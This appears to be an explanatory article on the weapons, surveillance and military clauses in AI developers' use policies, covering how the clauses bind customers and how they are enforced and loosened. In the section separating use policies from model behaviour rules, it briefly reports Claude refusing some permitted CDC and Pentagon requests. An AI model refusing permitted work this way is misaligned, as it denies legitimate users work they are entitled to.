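# Military and weapons clauses in AI developers' use policies, and how they are enforced

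## What a use policy is and whom it binds

Companies that build large AI models publish rules on what their customers may not do with them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and the models behind it, both prohibit customers from developing weapons and restrict the tracking and profiling of people. Both companies have also supplied models to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. If a customer, possibly an army, uses a model for something its developer forbids, the consequences depend partly on what that customer agreed to, which is often not the text on the developer's website. They depend more on where the model runs, because a company that cannot see a breach can do very little about it.

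Such rules are usually called an acceptable use policy, or use policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collects the policies of 30 developers. It defines a use policy as a developer's policy on how people can and cannot use its model, which lists forbidden content and fields of use and entitles the developer to punish users who violate it. Schools, employers and cloud companies had use policies before AI developers did. The closest parallel Klyman gives is from public libraries, some of which forbid visitors to make untraceable guns on their 3D printers. Like a language model, a 3D printer is a general-purpose machine, and its owner cannot know in advance what people will make with it.

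### How the rules become binding

A list of prohibitions on a web page is binding only if a contract or licence incorporates it. Developers have three ways of arranging this.

Most customers encounter the policy through terms of service. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a person accepts the contract, including the use policy, by using the service. Businesses come under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporate the policy "by reference", meaning that the contract makes the policy part of its terms by naming it rather than copying it in. The customer has so agreed to a text that the developer can rewrite. Anthropic may change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, and it does revise the policy. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an archive page that tracks the document. OpenAI's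 current version followed eight days later.

Large customers, especially governments, can negotiate. Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what such a contract might allow. OpenAI also grants case-by-case exceptions, which may require written terms and which cover only the approved partner, use and conditions. Such permissions, called government exceptions here, make the public policy a poor guide to what an army has promised. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such terms, and a lawsuit followed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in that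 case describes the version of Anthropic's policy in force for Pentagon work in January 2026. That version allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which the public text would not suggest, but still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The third form is a model licence. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's collection released their main model this way. Without user accounts, the developer has to attach the restrictions to the model itself. Meta, for instance, put them in the licence for its Llama 2 models. This is a copyright licence, which permits copying on certain conditions. Klyman points out that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights at all. If it doesn't, the conditions may have little legal basis.

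Anthropic says its policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people using its apps, businesses that build on its models, customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and end users of other companies' products that contain Claude. Those end users may never have agreed to anything with Anthropic directly, so in practice developers hold their customers responsible for them. Under OpenAI's services agreement for businesses, the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account and promises not to let end users break OpenAI's policies. Lawyers call passing a restriction down a chain of contracts flow-down, and a weak contract anywhere in the chain makes the restriction less effective.

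Anthropic restricts particular uses and does not exclude any industry, so an arms manufacturer may use Claude to write its payroll software but not to design a fuze. OpenAI also bars weapons work, and it must review and approve any use of its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement purposes beforehand.

The obligations also fall mostly on the customer. Anthropic "may" warn, slow down or cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but is not required to. Klyman argues that use policies serve partly to shift responsibility, and legal liability, from the developer to the user. The indemnity clauses support this view, since if an outsider sues Anthropic over a business customer's prohibited use of Claude, the customer must pay for the defence and any judgment.

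### What a use policy is not

Developers publish a good many other documents about their models, and press coverage tends to run them together.

A model card (or system card, for a whole product) is published alongside a model and describes its intended uses, test results and known limits. Some cards also list uses the developer considers out of scope. Klyman notes that cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences and terms of service generally do not refer to them. He gives the example of the research group EleutherAI, which warned in the card for its GPT-NeoX-20B model that the model was not a product and was unfit for unsupervised contact with people. It then released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no restrictions on use. A company that ignored the warning would have broken no agreement with EleutherAI, but the card could still be evidence of what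 the company knew if someone else sued. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* warns that a company building on another firm's model may face claims that it should have known about risks the card disclosed.

Rules for the model's behaviour are harder to distinguish from a use policy, because they often cover the same subjects. A use policy governs the customer, while behaviour rules govern what the model does. To enforce behaviour rules, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests or runs a classifier, a program that scores prompts or answers for signs of forbidden use and may block them. OpenAI (2026) drew this distinction in a June 2026 reply to the human rights organisation Amnesty International, separating "policy-level restrictions" on commercial users from model-level safeguards. A customer who gets a model to help with a task the policy forbids has still broken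 the contract. A model may also refuse a permitted request, and Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have violated anything.

This distinction can seem unimportant to a government customer, since the work doesn't get done either way. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even careless. A month later, the majority in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), applying a different statute, was more critical of refusals in general. Restrictions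 that Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the majority counted this among its reasons for upholding the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. The underlying worry is reasonable enough, because the parties can remove a contract clause by signing an amendment, while a trained disposition stays in the model until someone retrains it or supplies a different model.

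Companies also publish statements of principle. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a set of National Security Principles in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) and wrote that they applied to its existing work with the Pentagon. It described the restrictions already in its Pentagon contract as "consistent with" the principles, which is a weaker claim than saying that the contract contains them. A company can withdraw or reword such a public promise whenever it likes, though doing so would be somewhat embarrassing, and the promise places no obligations on customers. But a company can later turn its principles into binding terms. OpenAI's policy that took effect on November 20 requires national security and law enforcement customers to comply with prohibitions set out in the principles, including those on mass domestic surveillance. What OpenAI had promised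 in July therefore came to bind those customers too, at least those whose contracts incorporate the public policy.

### Four routes to a model

Where a model runs settles who holds the records of its use and who can switch it off.

The simplest route is the developer's own service, either an app or a programming interface (API) that lets a customer's software send prompts to the developer's computers. The prompts and answers pass through the developer's systems, so the developer can monitor them and can itself suspend the account.

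Many organisations instead reach a model through a cloud provider such as Google or Amazon, or through a contractor that has built the model into its own product. The developer then sees much less. In its March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) told customers that it received usage data, such as the volume of their use, but not what they sent or got back. Records of that content stay with the cloud company or the customer, and the company that runs the account is best placed to close it. That company may have a use policy that differs from the developer's, and Klyman could not establish how far private agreements between developers and distributors alter the published rules. OpenAI now tries to keep some control by requiring businesses to get its approval before they give third parties direct access to its models.

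On a closed government network, the developer supplies a copy of the model, and the government or its main contractor runs it on systems that the developer cannot reach. Anthropic has supplied the Pentagon this way with Claude Gov, its versions of Claude for US national security customers. According to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a limited monitoring tool in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot see the prompts, or alter or shut down the model once it is in place. The government holds the records and can shut the model down. Anthropic still controls the supply of newer models, because a deployed Claude model does not update itself the way ordinary software does and the customer has to ask for a newer one.

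The last case is downloaded weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines without the developer's involvement, and can keep or delete any records. Once they have the weights, nobody can cut off their access to the downloaded copy.

### What enforcement takes

Enforcing a use policy requires a rule that binds the particular customer, a way to detect violations, someone entitled to act on them, and a consequence.

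Suppose a business with an ordinary Anthropic account starts using Claude to write targeting software for an armed drone. The public policy prohibits this, since it expressly covers software for targeting and fire control and the business has no exception. Anthropic has two ways to find out. Its Safeguards Team monitors use of the service, and the commercial terms require the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who it is and what it is doing. Those requests matter because what the monitoring finds will often be ambiguous. For example, it is hard to tell from code that tracks a moving object what the object is.

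Anthropic may suspend access as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users is breaking the policy, without first having to prove it. To end the contract for a breach, Anthropic must give the customer 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, though it can also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice. A customer who disagrees can take the dispute to a single arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin after trying for 45 days to settle it informally. Arbitration is usually private, which is one reason to expect few public rulings on what these clauses mean.

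Losing access is the most serious consequence of breaking the policy, well ahead of financial liability. Under the commercial terms, neither side can recover indirect losses from the other, and direct damages are capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A business that spent $50,000 on Claude in that period therefore risks at most another $50,000 in a damages claim by Anthropic. The duty to cover lawsuits by outsiders has no such cap, but it applies only if an outsider finds out about the use and sues. Anthropic could also seek an order to stop the forbidden use, if it knew about it.

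Each of the other routes removes some of this. A cloud customer may have the same obligations to Anthropic, but Anthropic sees only how much the customer uses the model. When someone downloads the weights, the licence may contain the rule, but the developer can enforce it only by finding that person and suing, and only if the licence holds up. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, on the Pentagon's systems, the use policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. When OpenAI signed its own deal for classified work in 2026, its *Our agreement with the Department of War* faulted other laboratories for relying mainly on use policies in national security deployments, and maintained that OpenAI's arrangement offered better protection. OpenAI was promoting its own deal over its competitors', but its criticism of policy-only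 protection fits what the court found. A developer in that position can still sue for breach of contract or decline to supply the next model, but it would need to know what the military had done to have good reason for either, and the military keeps the logs.

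## What the weapons, surveillance and military clauses prohibit

Of the 30 AI developers' use policies that Klyman collected in April 2024, only seven named weapons and only seven named surveillance. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26.

To get these numbers, Klyman looked for restrictions first in each developer's terms of service, then in the licence of its main model, and then in any separate document that one of those made binding. Klyman read every policy line by line and recorded which developers had each of the 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had 69 of them, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere had 46 each, and the startup Writer had 14. A policy counted under a category only if its wording was nearly identical, so a developer that banned "military" work without writing "weapons" may well have fallen outside the seven. Presumably, more than seven policies restricted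 weapons work in some way.

More than two years later, the large developers still differ on whether a customer may design a rifle, for example. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it in the policies that took effect in November 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on December 17, 2024, mentions neither weapons nor armed forces. Elon Musk's company xAI, which was not in Klyman's collection, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. The version of August 14, 2026 (SpaceXSI, 2026) forbids developing biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons, categories that do not include rifles.

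Two other developers' policies cover military use in general. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a family of downloadable models from 2025, lists "military" and "warfare" uses among those that risk death or injury, along with espionage, guns and illegal weapons. The French company Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits content related to "weapons development, military and warfare". The ban that OpenAI dropped in January 2024 used the same words, as quoted by Fox News.

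Mistral's clause also shows how hard these texts are to date. The version above took effect on November 28, 2025. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Illegal Activities* shows the clause still in place in May 2026, and the three edits that its *Change record* (2026) lists for June did not change it. ConductAtlas detected another change on September 3, but the copy it captured eight days later was still dated June 11. The weapons wording is therefore certain only up to June, and a customer who relies on the printed date could miss an edit.

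In China, the government sets some of the prohibitions that developers must include. Klyman included three Chinese developers. DeepSeek put its restrictions in its terms of use, Baidu in the user agreement for its ERNIE chatbot, and 01.ai in a model licence. Chinese rules of July 2023 require providers of generative AI services to act against users who break the law with them, by warning those users, limiting functions or ending the service. Regulatory guidance from February 2024 adds 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including subverting state power and endangering national security. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House required developers to restrict any particular use. But the Chinese prohibitions that Klyman quotes protect the state from people who use the AI, and a ban on endangering national security is unlikely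 to restrict China's own military. Klyman's record of the three companies ends in April 2024, so their terms may have changed since.

### Four kinds of rule

A developer can ban an object, such as a nerve agent, an activity, such as designing or buying weapons, a type of customer, such as an army, or an effect, such as somebody's death. Most policies combine these, and each kind of ban has its own gaps.

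Bans on particular objects work best for things that almost nobody has a good reason to make. SpaceXSI's policy has little else on weapons, so any rule against helping a customer with an anti-tank missile would have to come from another part of the policy. OpenAI covers "conventional weapons or CBRNE", an abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Anthropic also bars work on the precursors of such weapons, on the means of delivering them, and on making a pathogen deadlier or harder to detect, all of which could happen well before a weapon exists.

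Meta's policy for Llama instead borrows lists from US law. It bans materials and activities covered by the US arms-export regulations, known as ITAR, or by two US statutes on biological and chemical weapons. An advantage is that officials have already written down what counts. But the government wrote ITAR to control exports, so the scope of Meta's ban depends partly on US trade policy.

How much a clause prohibits depends largely on the activities it names. OpenAI prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use". Read literally, this stops a police force from asking ChatGPT to compare quotes for pistols, and perhaps a hunter from asking which shotgun to buy, though it is hard to believe OpenAI intends that. Anthropic forbids customers to acquire conventional weapons illegally, or to acquire chemical or nuclear weapons at all. It also bans developing or operating software for "targeting,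 fire control, or engagement", and mounting weapons on drones or vehicles.

Rules like these don't cover most of what armies do. An officer who plans fuel deliveries for a tank brigade is not developing or firing a weapon, although the brigade cannot fight without the fuel. OpenAI covers this gap by requiring approval for national security purposes. Meta and Mistral cover it, at least in the text of their policies, by naming military activity as a whole, but it is unclear how far that term extends and whether it includes, for example, scheduling staff at a military hospital.

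Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how the same policy applies to critical infrastructure. An electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, but a registered operator of critical infrastructure may use it for unrelated work. By the same logic, an army could use Llama to schedule hospital staff, but Meta has not said so. The FAQ explains "disinformation" and "critical infrastructure" but not "military" or "warfare". It invites government agencies that want to use Llama for a prohibited purpose to send a request.

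Mistral's military clause is weaker than it looks because it appears in a list of examples of illegal activity, so a defence ministry could argue that it does not cover lawful military work. The policy also does not apply to Mistral's open models, or to its products when they run on the customer's or a partner's infrastructure, and a ministry would probably use one of these. In an AFP report carried by Space War, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company's responsibility lay in choosing "who we work with" and guaranteed customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation". These statements are hard to reconcile with a general ban on military use, and they suggest that the clause is mainly a rule for people using Mistral's own apps and platform.

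Rules about who can be a customer are rare in the public policies, and none of the six developers bars armed forces by name. OpenAI's approval requirement comes close, but it depends on the purpose of the work, so a private contractor doing intelligence work needs approval just as an agency does.

The rules on who can be a customer mostly concern geography and sanctions. Anthropic prohibits providing access to Claude in breach of its list of supported regions. Meta's August 2026 terms for the models it hosts, which ConductAtlas archives, require customers to confirm that neither they nor their users are targets of trade sanctions. These terms incorporate a separate use policy from Llama's, so Llama's military clause may not apply to the hosted models.

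A rule about who may be a customer can be easy to get around. The licences for Llama models that handle images as well as text exclude companies based in the EU. But Meta confirms that an EU company's subsidiary may use these models if it is based outside the EU and its parent takes no part in the development. The subsidiary may also sell the resulting product to customers in the EU. Similarly, an army that a developer had turned away could try to get access through a contractor. This kind of rule also doesn't limit what customers may do once they are accepted.

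Google relies most on rules about effects. Its customers may not generate content that facilitates violence or that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". SpaceXSI similarly forbids using its service to "critically harm" human life or to destroy property. Such rules can cover tools that nobody thought to list. But they are hard to apply to work done long before any harm, since an engineer who writes guidance code has not yet hurt anyone. And if helping with violence is always forbidden, no army could use the product for fighting, yet Google is among the companies that Washington has chosen for defence contracts, according to the AFP report in Space War. Google may make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms, an argument that any government at war would readily make.

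Surveillance clauses are also mostly effect rules, and they usually depend on consent. An older version of Anthropic's policy barred businesses from tracking people "covertly". The current version forbids targeting or tracking people without their consent by monitoring things like their location, movements, communications or associations, even if the monitoring is done openly. It expressly covers analysis of "previously collected data", so a customer cannot avoid the rule by buying the records from someone else. Suspects rarely consent to surveillance, so a consent rule excludes nearly all police surveillance, and Anthropic lists monitoring in law enforcement investigations as a prohibited use. The policy still allows aggregated or anonymised analysis.

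OpenAI forbids customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. It also has narrower bans, including one on "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", such as scanning a crowd for a wanted face. The wording of that ban doesn't cover running the same software on last week's recordings, though the general privacy rule might.

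### Five tasks under four policies

The table applies four policies to five requests that a government agency or its contractor might make if it has accepted only the public policy and has no exception. The entries are interpretations of the policies' wording. No court has ruled on them, and the companies could well read their own clauses differently.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
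|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating intercepted foreign calls | Probably prohibited, as monitoring communications | Prohibited without approval, as an intelligence purpose | Unclear: is translation "monitoring"? | Probably prohibited, as "espionage" |
| Ranking targets in drone video for a human to approve | Prohibited, as "targeting" | Prohibited without approval; unclear whether it is also weapons "use" | Probably prohibited if the targets are people | Unclear: a human makes the final decision |
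| Writing control software for an autonomous munition | Prohibited | Prohibited | Unclear: no weapons clause | Unclear: no clause on conventional weapons |
| Searching bulk location data on the country's own citizens | Prohibited if it tracks individuals | Prohibited without people's authorisation | Prohibited, unless Google finds a public benefit | Unclear: may count as violating privacy |
| Designing a nerve agent | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited, as making an illegal substance | Prohibited |

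The nerve agent is the only case that all the policies treat the same way, by prohibiting it. Google's policy does so without mentioning weapons, through its ban on instructions for synthesising illegal or regulated substances.

The four companies' policies differ most on the munition. Anthropic and OpenAI ban weapons development in general, so their bans apply whether or not the munition picks its own targets. Under the other two policies, anyone arguing that the work is prohibited would have to point to the harm the finished weapon might do, and the engineer could reply that the software alone harms nobody and that the weapon is legal.

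The intercepted calls are harder to judge because someone else intercepted them and the model only translates. Anthropic's clause concerns tracking a person, and translating a batch of calls between strangers does not obviously count as tracking. But Anthropic treats foreign intelligence analysis as work for a government exception, which would have little purpose if the public policy already allowed it. SpaceXSI uses the most direct word, "espionage", but lists it under an instruction to comply with the law, and intelligence agencies generally spy with their own government's legal authority. The word also appears among examples of harmful or abusive conduct, so "probably prohibited" seems the better reading.

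In the drone video case, the human's approval changes nothing under Anthropic's public policy. A qualified person's review makes some other risky uses acceptable, such as screening loan applications, but the weapons section contains no such allowance. The policy also counts "battlefield management" as a form of tracking people, so two separate prohibitions apply to the task. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions in national security "without human review", but a human does review here, which leaves its ban on weapons use. That ban could cover only firing a weapon, or it could also cover picking the target. The second reading seems more natural, since a ranked list of targets has no other purpose, but nothing in the policy settles which is right.

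Anthropic's policy can allow one query of a location database and prohibit another query of the same database. Counting how many phones crossed a bridge on Sunday is aggregated analysis, which Anthropic allows provided the customer does not then use it for tracking. Asking where one particular phone spends its nights is tracking, which the policy prohibits.

### What the undefined words do

Part of the uncertainty in the table comes from what the companies chose to regulate, and much of the rest comes from ordinary words they leave undefined. Anthropic defines "minor" and "qualified person" but not "weapon". Its policy refers to "weapons functionalities of weapons systems", which implies that a weapons system also has other functions, presumably including a fighter jet's cabin heating. Navigation is harder to classify because it has an ordinary use on a transport plane but is most of what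 makes a cruise missile dangerous.

Drones present the same difficulty, but starting from a permitted use. Anthropic lets customers connect Claude to a drone that flies where people may be present if a qualified person can monitor and stop it, and if something other than the model enforces its safety limits. If someone attaches a grenade to the drone, the weapons ban applies, even if the flight code has not changed. Anthropic tries to cover such conversions by including "retrofitted hardware" designed to deliver lethal force, but whether the ban applies then depends on the designer's intent, which a customer has good reason not to disclose.

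The policies mostly avoid the question of whether malicious software is a weapon by covering it under separate rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) announced a section on attacks against computers and networks, and the company's current policy allows security work that the system's owner has authorised. An army breaking into an enemy's network does not have that authorisation, so the published policy forbids the operation whether or not the software counts as a weapon.

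A ban on surveillance is easier to interpret when a company spells out the conduct it means. Google and SpaceXSI do not use the word. OpenAI uses it once, in the undefined phrase "mass domestic surveillance". An agency might hold location records on every adult in the country and search them for a single suspect. An official who wanted to run the search would say that the rule applies to searches, and that this one concerns only one person. A civil liberties lawyer would say that it applies to the database, which covers every adult. The official's position is harder to defend if the agency runs thousands of such searches a day, but the policy does not set a number at which they become mass surveillance.

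The word "autonomous" hardly matters in the public policies, because a company that forbids all weapons development doesn't need to distinguish autonomous weapons from others. OpenAI's policy does not contain the word, and the weapons section of Anthropic's uses it only to describe platforms on which customers may not mount weapons. The word becomes important when a government exception replaces the general ban with a narrower one, such as OpenAI's condition for the Pentagon that its technology must not "direct autonomous weapons systems".

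A munition might circle over an area, select a vehicle and attack it unless an operator objects within ten seconds. If an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action, this munition qualifies, because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. The manufacturer could still fairly describe it as a weapon with human review. For loans, medical treatment and similar decisions about individuals, Anthropic requires that the reviewer "meaningfully review" the recommendation and have the authority to change it. Neither Anthropic's weapons section nor OpenAI's public policy sets out a comparable test for a weapon's operator.

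## How developers loosened their military bans from 2024

### OpenAI's edit of January 2024

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned any "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Under the new version, customers could not "use our service to harm yourself or others". It gave "develop or use weapons" as an example of harm and no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the change, which became public two days later through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change had mostly gone unnoticed until then.

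OpenAI kept its ban on developing weapons and added a ban on using them, which the old text had not named. An OpenAI spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the rule applied to the military like anyone else, and that it also covered injuring people, destroying property and breaking into computer systems. Felix would not say whether "harm" covered all military use, though on a natural reading it doesn't. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military work that doesn't involve making or using weapons, such as processing procurement orders or planning a supply route.

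OpenAI gave two explanations for removing its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. The first was that a broad principle like "Don't harm others" is easy to grasp. In the changelog below its current policy, OpenAI still describes the revision as making the text "clearer". This can hardly be the whole reason, because "military and warfare" was already clear. The second, more plausible explanation was that OpenAI wanted to do some national security work. It was "already working" with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. According to a statement carried by Verdict, it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" use would have allowed this.

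The DARPA work may therefore have begun while the old ban was still on the website. Judging by custom versions of ChatGPT that The Intercept reviewed, US military personnel also appear to have been using it already to speed up their paperwork, so the edit partly brought the policy into line with existing practice. In 2023, OpenAI had declined to say whether it would enforce the ban.

The change also applied to existing customers, because OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) made the usage policies part of the contract. A defence contractor who used ChatGPT to sort purchase orders was arguably in breach on January 9 but probably compliant on January 11, without having signed anything new.

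### What OpenAI did with the room it had made

Since then, OpenAI's public weapons clause has become more detailed. The version that took effect on October 29, 2025 banned procuring weapons as well as developing and using them, and specified that the ban included conventional weapons. It also required OpenAI's review and approval for "national security or intelligence purposes". This brought back an old practice for one kind of work, since OpenAI had made all developers wait for approval of their applications until late 2022. The November 2026 revision extended the requirement to law enforcement. The public policy is now stricter for customers without an approval than it was just after the 2024 edit.

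Since 2024, OpenAI has loosened its military restrictions by widening what it is prepared to approve. Its July 2026 principles for national security work do not categorically exclude offensive military operations. Uses related to targeting are also "not categorically disallowed", although systems that automate much of the process require "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or oversight.

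OpenAI's principles call for "appropriate human judgment" but do not require a person to approve each action. People must decide beforehand what type of target a system may engage, for how long and over what area. Taken literally, this would allow an autonomous weapon that picks its own targets within those limits. OpenAI's Pentagon contract appears stricter because it bans directing autonomous weapons systems. The principles also seem to conflict with Felix's assurance in 2024 that no military could use the technology to use weapons, unless helping to choose a target doesn't count as using a weapon.

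OpenAI expects its decisions on individual requests to build up into a kind of "case law", but it has promised to share those precedents only within the company, so outsiders may learn the principles but not how OpenAI applies them.

### Anthropic's exceptions and Meta's permission

Anthropic kept its public restrictions and wrote exceptions into particular contracts. Its June 2024 post *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that two Claude models were available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. Selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law allowed it, for example to help stop human traffickers, expose sabotage or secret influence campaigns, and warn of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on designing or using weapons, on disinformation, on censorship and on malicious cyber operations stayed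 in place. The exceptions applied only to models at "AI Safety Level 2" in Anthropic's framework for managing the risks of its models.

Anthropic's help page lists what the company considers when it chooses agencies, including an agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces. Such an exception changes nobody else's contract, so ordinary customers needed no notice of it. They did get notice of a general revision at about the same time. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced the revision on May 10, and it took effect on June 6.

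Anthropic then widened its exceptions. When it introduced Claude Gov in June 2025, it expected agencies to use the models for "operational support and strategic planning" as well as intelligence analysis, according to The Washington Times (2025). By January 2026, the Pentagon version of the policy, as described by the California court, also allowed offensive cyber operations. Its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare were narrower than the restrictions on Anthropic's help page, which cover domestic surveillance of any scale and any design or use of weapons. However, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported that Anthropic still restricted domestic surveillance by the agencies it supplied.

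Meta also kept its ban and announced who was exempt. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), by Meta's president of global affairs, announced in November 2024 that the Llama models were available to US agencies working on defence and national security and to their private partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Meta soon extended the permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Meta, 2025) then added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the EU.

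Meta wrote Llama's licence and can waive its conditions, so a commentary in Startup Daily wasn't quite right to say that the decision to open Llama to the Pentagon "appears to contravene Meta's own policy". Even so, Meta kept the ban on military use in the policy for Llama 4, released months later. Brazil's defence ministry would therefore need Meta's permission to plan an operation with Llama, whereas the US Army already has permission.

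Clegg also did not list which prohibitions still applied to the exempted users, although Anthropic had done so for the agencies it exempted, so it is unclear whether Lockheed Martin could use Llama to design a missile. He wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for deploying it ethically and in accordance with international law.

Meta made the change alone and with immediate effect, and it applied only to the named governments and their partners. Meta could also rewrite the ban itself, because the licence reproduced on the download page for its *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* incorporates a use policy kept on Meta's website. The passage that incorporates the policy does not specify whether an edit would bind people who had already downloaded the model.

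### Google's withdrawal of its pledges

Google's change in February 2025 concerned its principles, which limited what Google itself would do. They were never part of its use policy.

The principles grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After thousands of employees signed a petition against it in 2018 and several resigned, Google decided not to renew its contract. That June, Google published a list of technologies it would not design or deploy. The list covered technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people; surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"; and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue,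 but that its cloud business would "not pursue certain types of government contracts".

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of pledges that had ruled out building weapons. The accompanying post, Google's *Responsible AI*, did not mention the pledges. According to The Daily Beast's *Google Quietly Lifts Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons*, a note added to the 2018 post directed readers to the new principles. Google would now assess weapons projects, considering whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks and whether a project needed custom research or only widely available technology. It also promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights."

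Google's revision of its AI principles did not change what existing customers could do, because its use policy had no weapons clause to remove. But it let Google bid for contracts it had previously ruled out. Google gave the public no warning. Its staff had no say either, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025). Two weeks later, three US senators wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* (Senator Markey's office, 2025), they asked why Google had made the change and whether it was already developing anything "that could be considered a weapon".

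### The arguments for and against

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all justified the changes by citing work that few people would object to, such as securing software, finding human traffickers and repairing aircraft. A ban on everything military does rule out this useful work, which is a reason for a narrow exception like the one Anthropic first wrote. It doesn't justify much of what followed. Meta's first announcement already included planning operations, and OpenAI went from securing open-source software to considering targeting requests in two and a half years.

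Some of OpenAI's critics expected this. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept in January 2024 that the edit left room for supporting an army's operational systems without developing a weapon in the narrow sense. Suchman thought it would be "disingenuous" to separate a weapon from the command systems that direct it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about the risks of military use with OpenAI researchers, objected that the new policy emphasised legality over safety. Khlaaf pointed out that much military work is lawful, and that models that invent facts could still make it deadlier for civilians. Later contracts that let the Pentagon use models for any lawful purpose support Khlaaf's reading of where the policy was heading. Whether the models are accurate enough depends on the task and has to be tested for each model.

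The companies' more ambitious argument is that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves, and that elected governments should decide how to use it. OpenAI wrote in its 2026 principles that such questions should not belong to "a small group of private actors". This argument has considerable merit, because nobody elected OpenAI and it is odd to want a company's lawyers to decide how a country may defend itself. Meta's choice of partners fits the argument, since all the countries it named are democracies. OpenAI is less consistent. It accepts that some important US allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework" and that strategic alignment may count in their favour, though not decisively.

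The argument also relies on democratic law to set adequate limits, but US law may not do so for surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that US authorities can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. OpenAI seems to accept that existing law is insufficient, since it keeps its own ban on mass domestic surveillance and said in July 2026 that it supported legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

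Competition with China matters most for Meta. Clegg expected one open standard for AI to spread around the world and wanted it to be American. Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers in China had adapted Llama for military purposes. If American contractors obey a licence's military ban and foreign armies ignore it, it holds back only the Americans. This is probably the best argument for Meta's permission, but it doesn't apply to a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because that developer can refuse to serve a foreign army. Google made a vaguer version of the argument when it cited a "global competition" for AI leadership.

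Human Rights Watch argued in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) that voluntary guidelines cannot replace law. It was unsure how far Google had followed its old principles, but noted that employees could at least cite them when objecting to a project. Amnesty International warned in *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025) that Google could now sell technology for mass surveillance and drone strikes.

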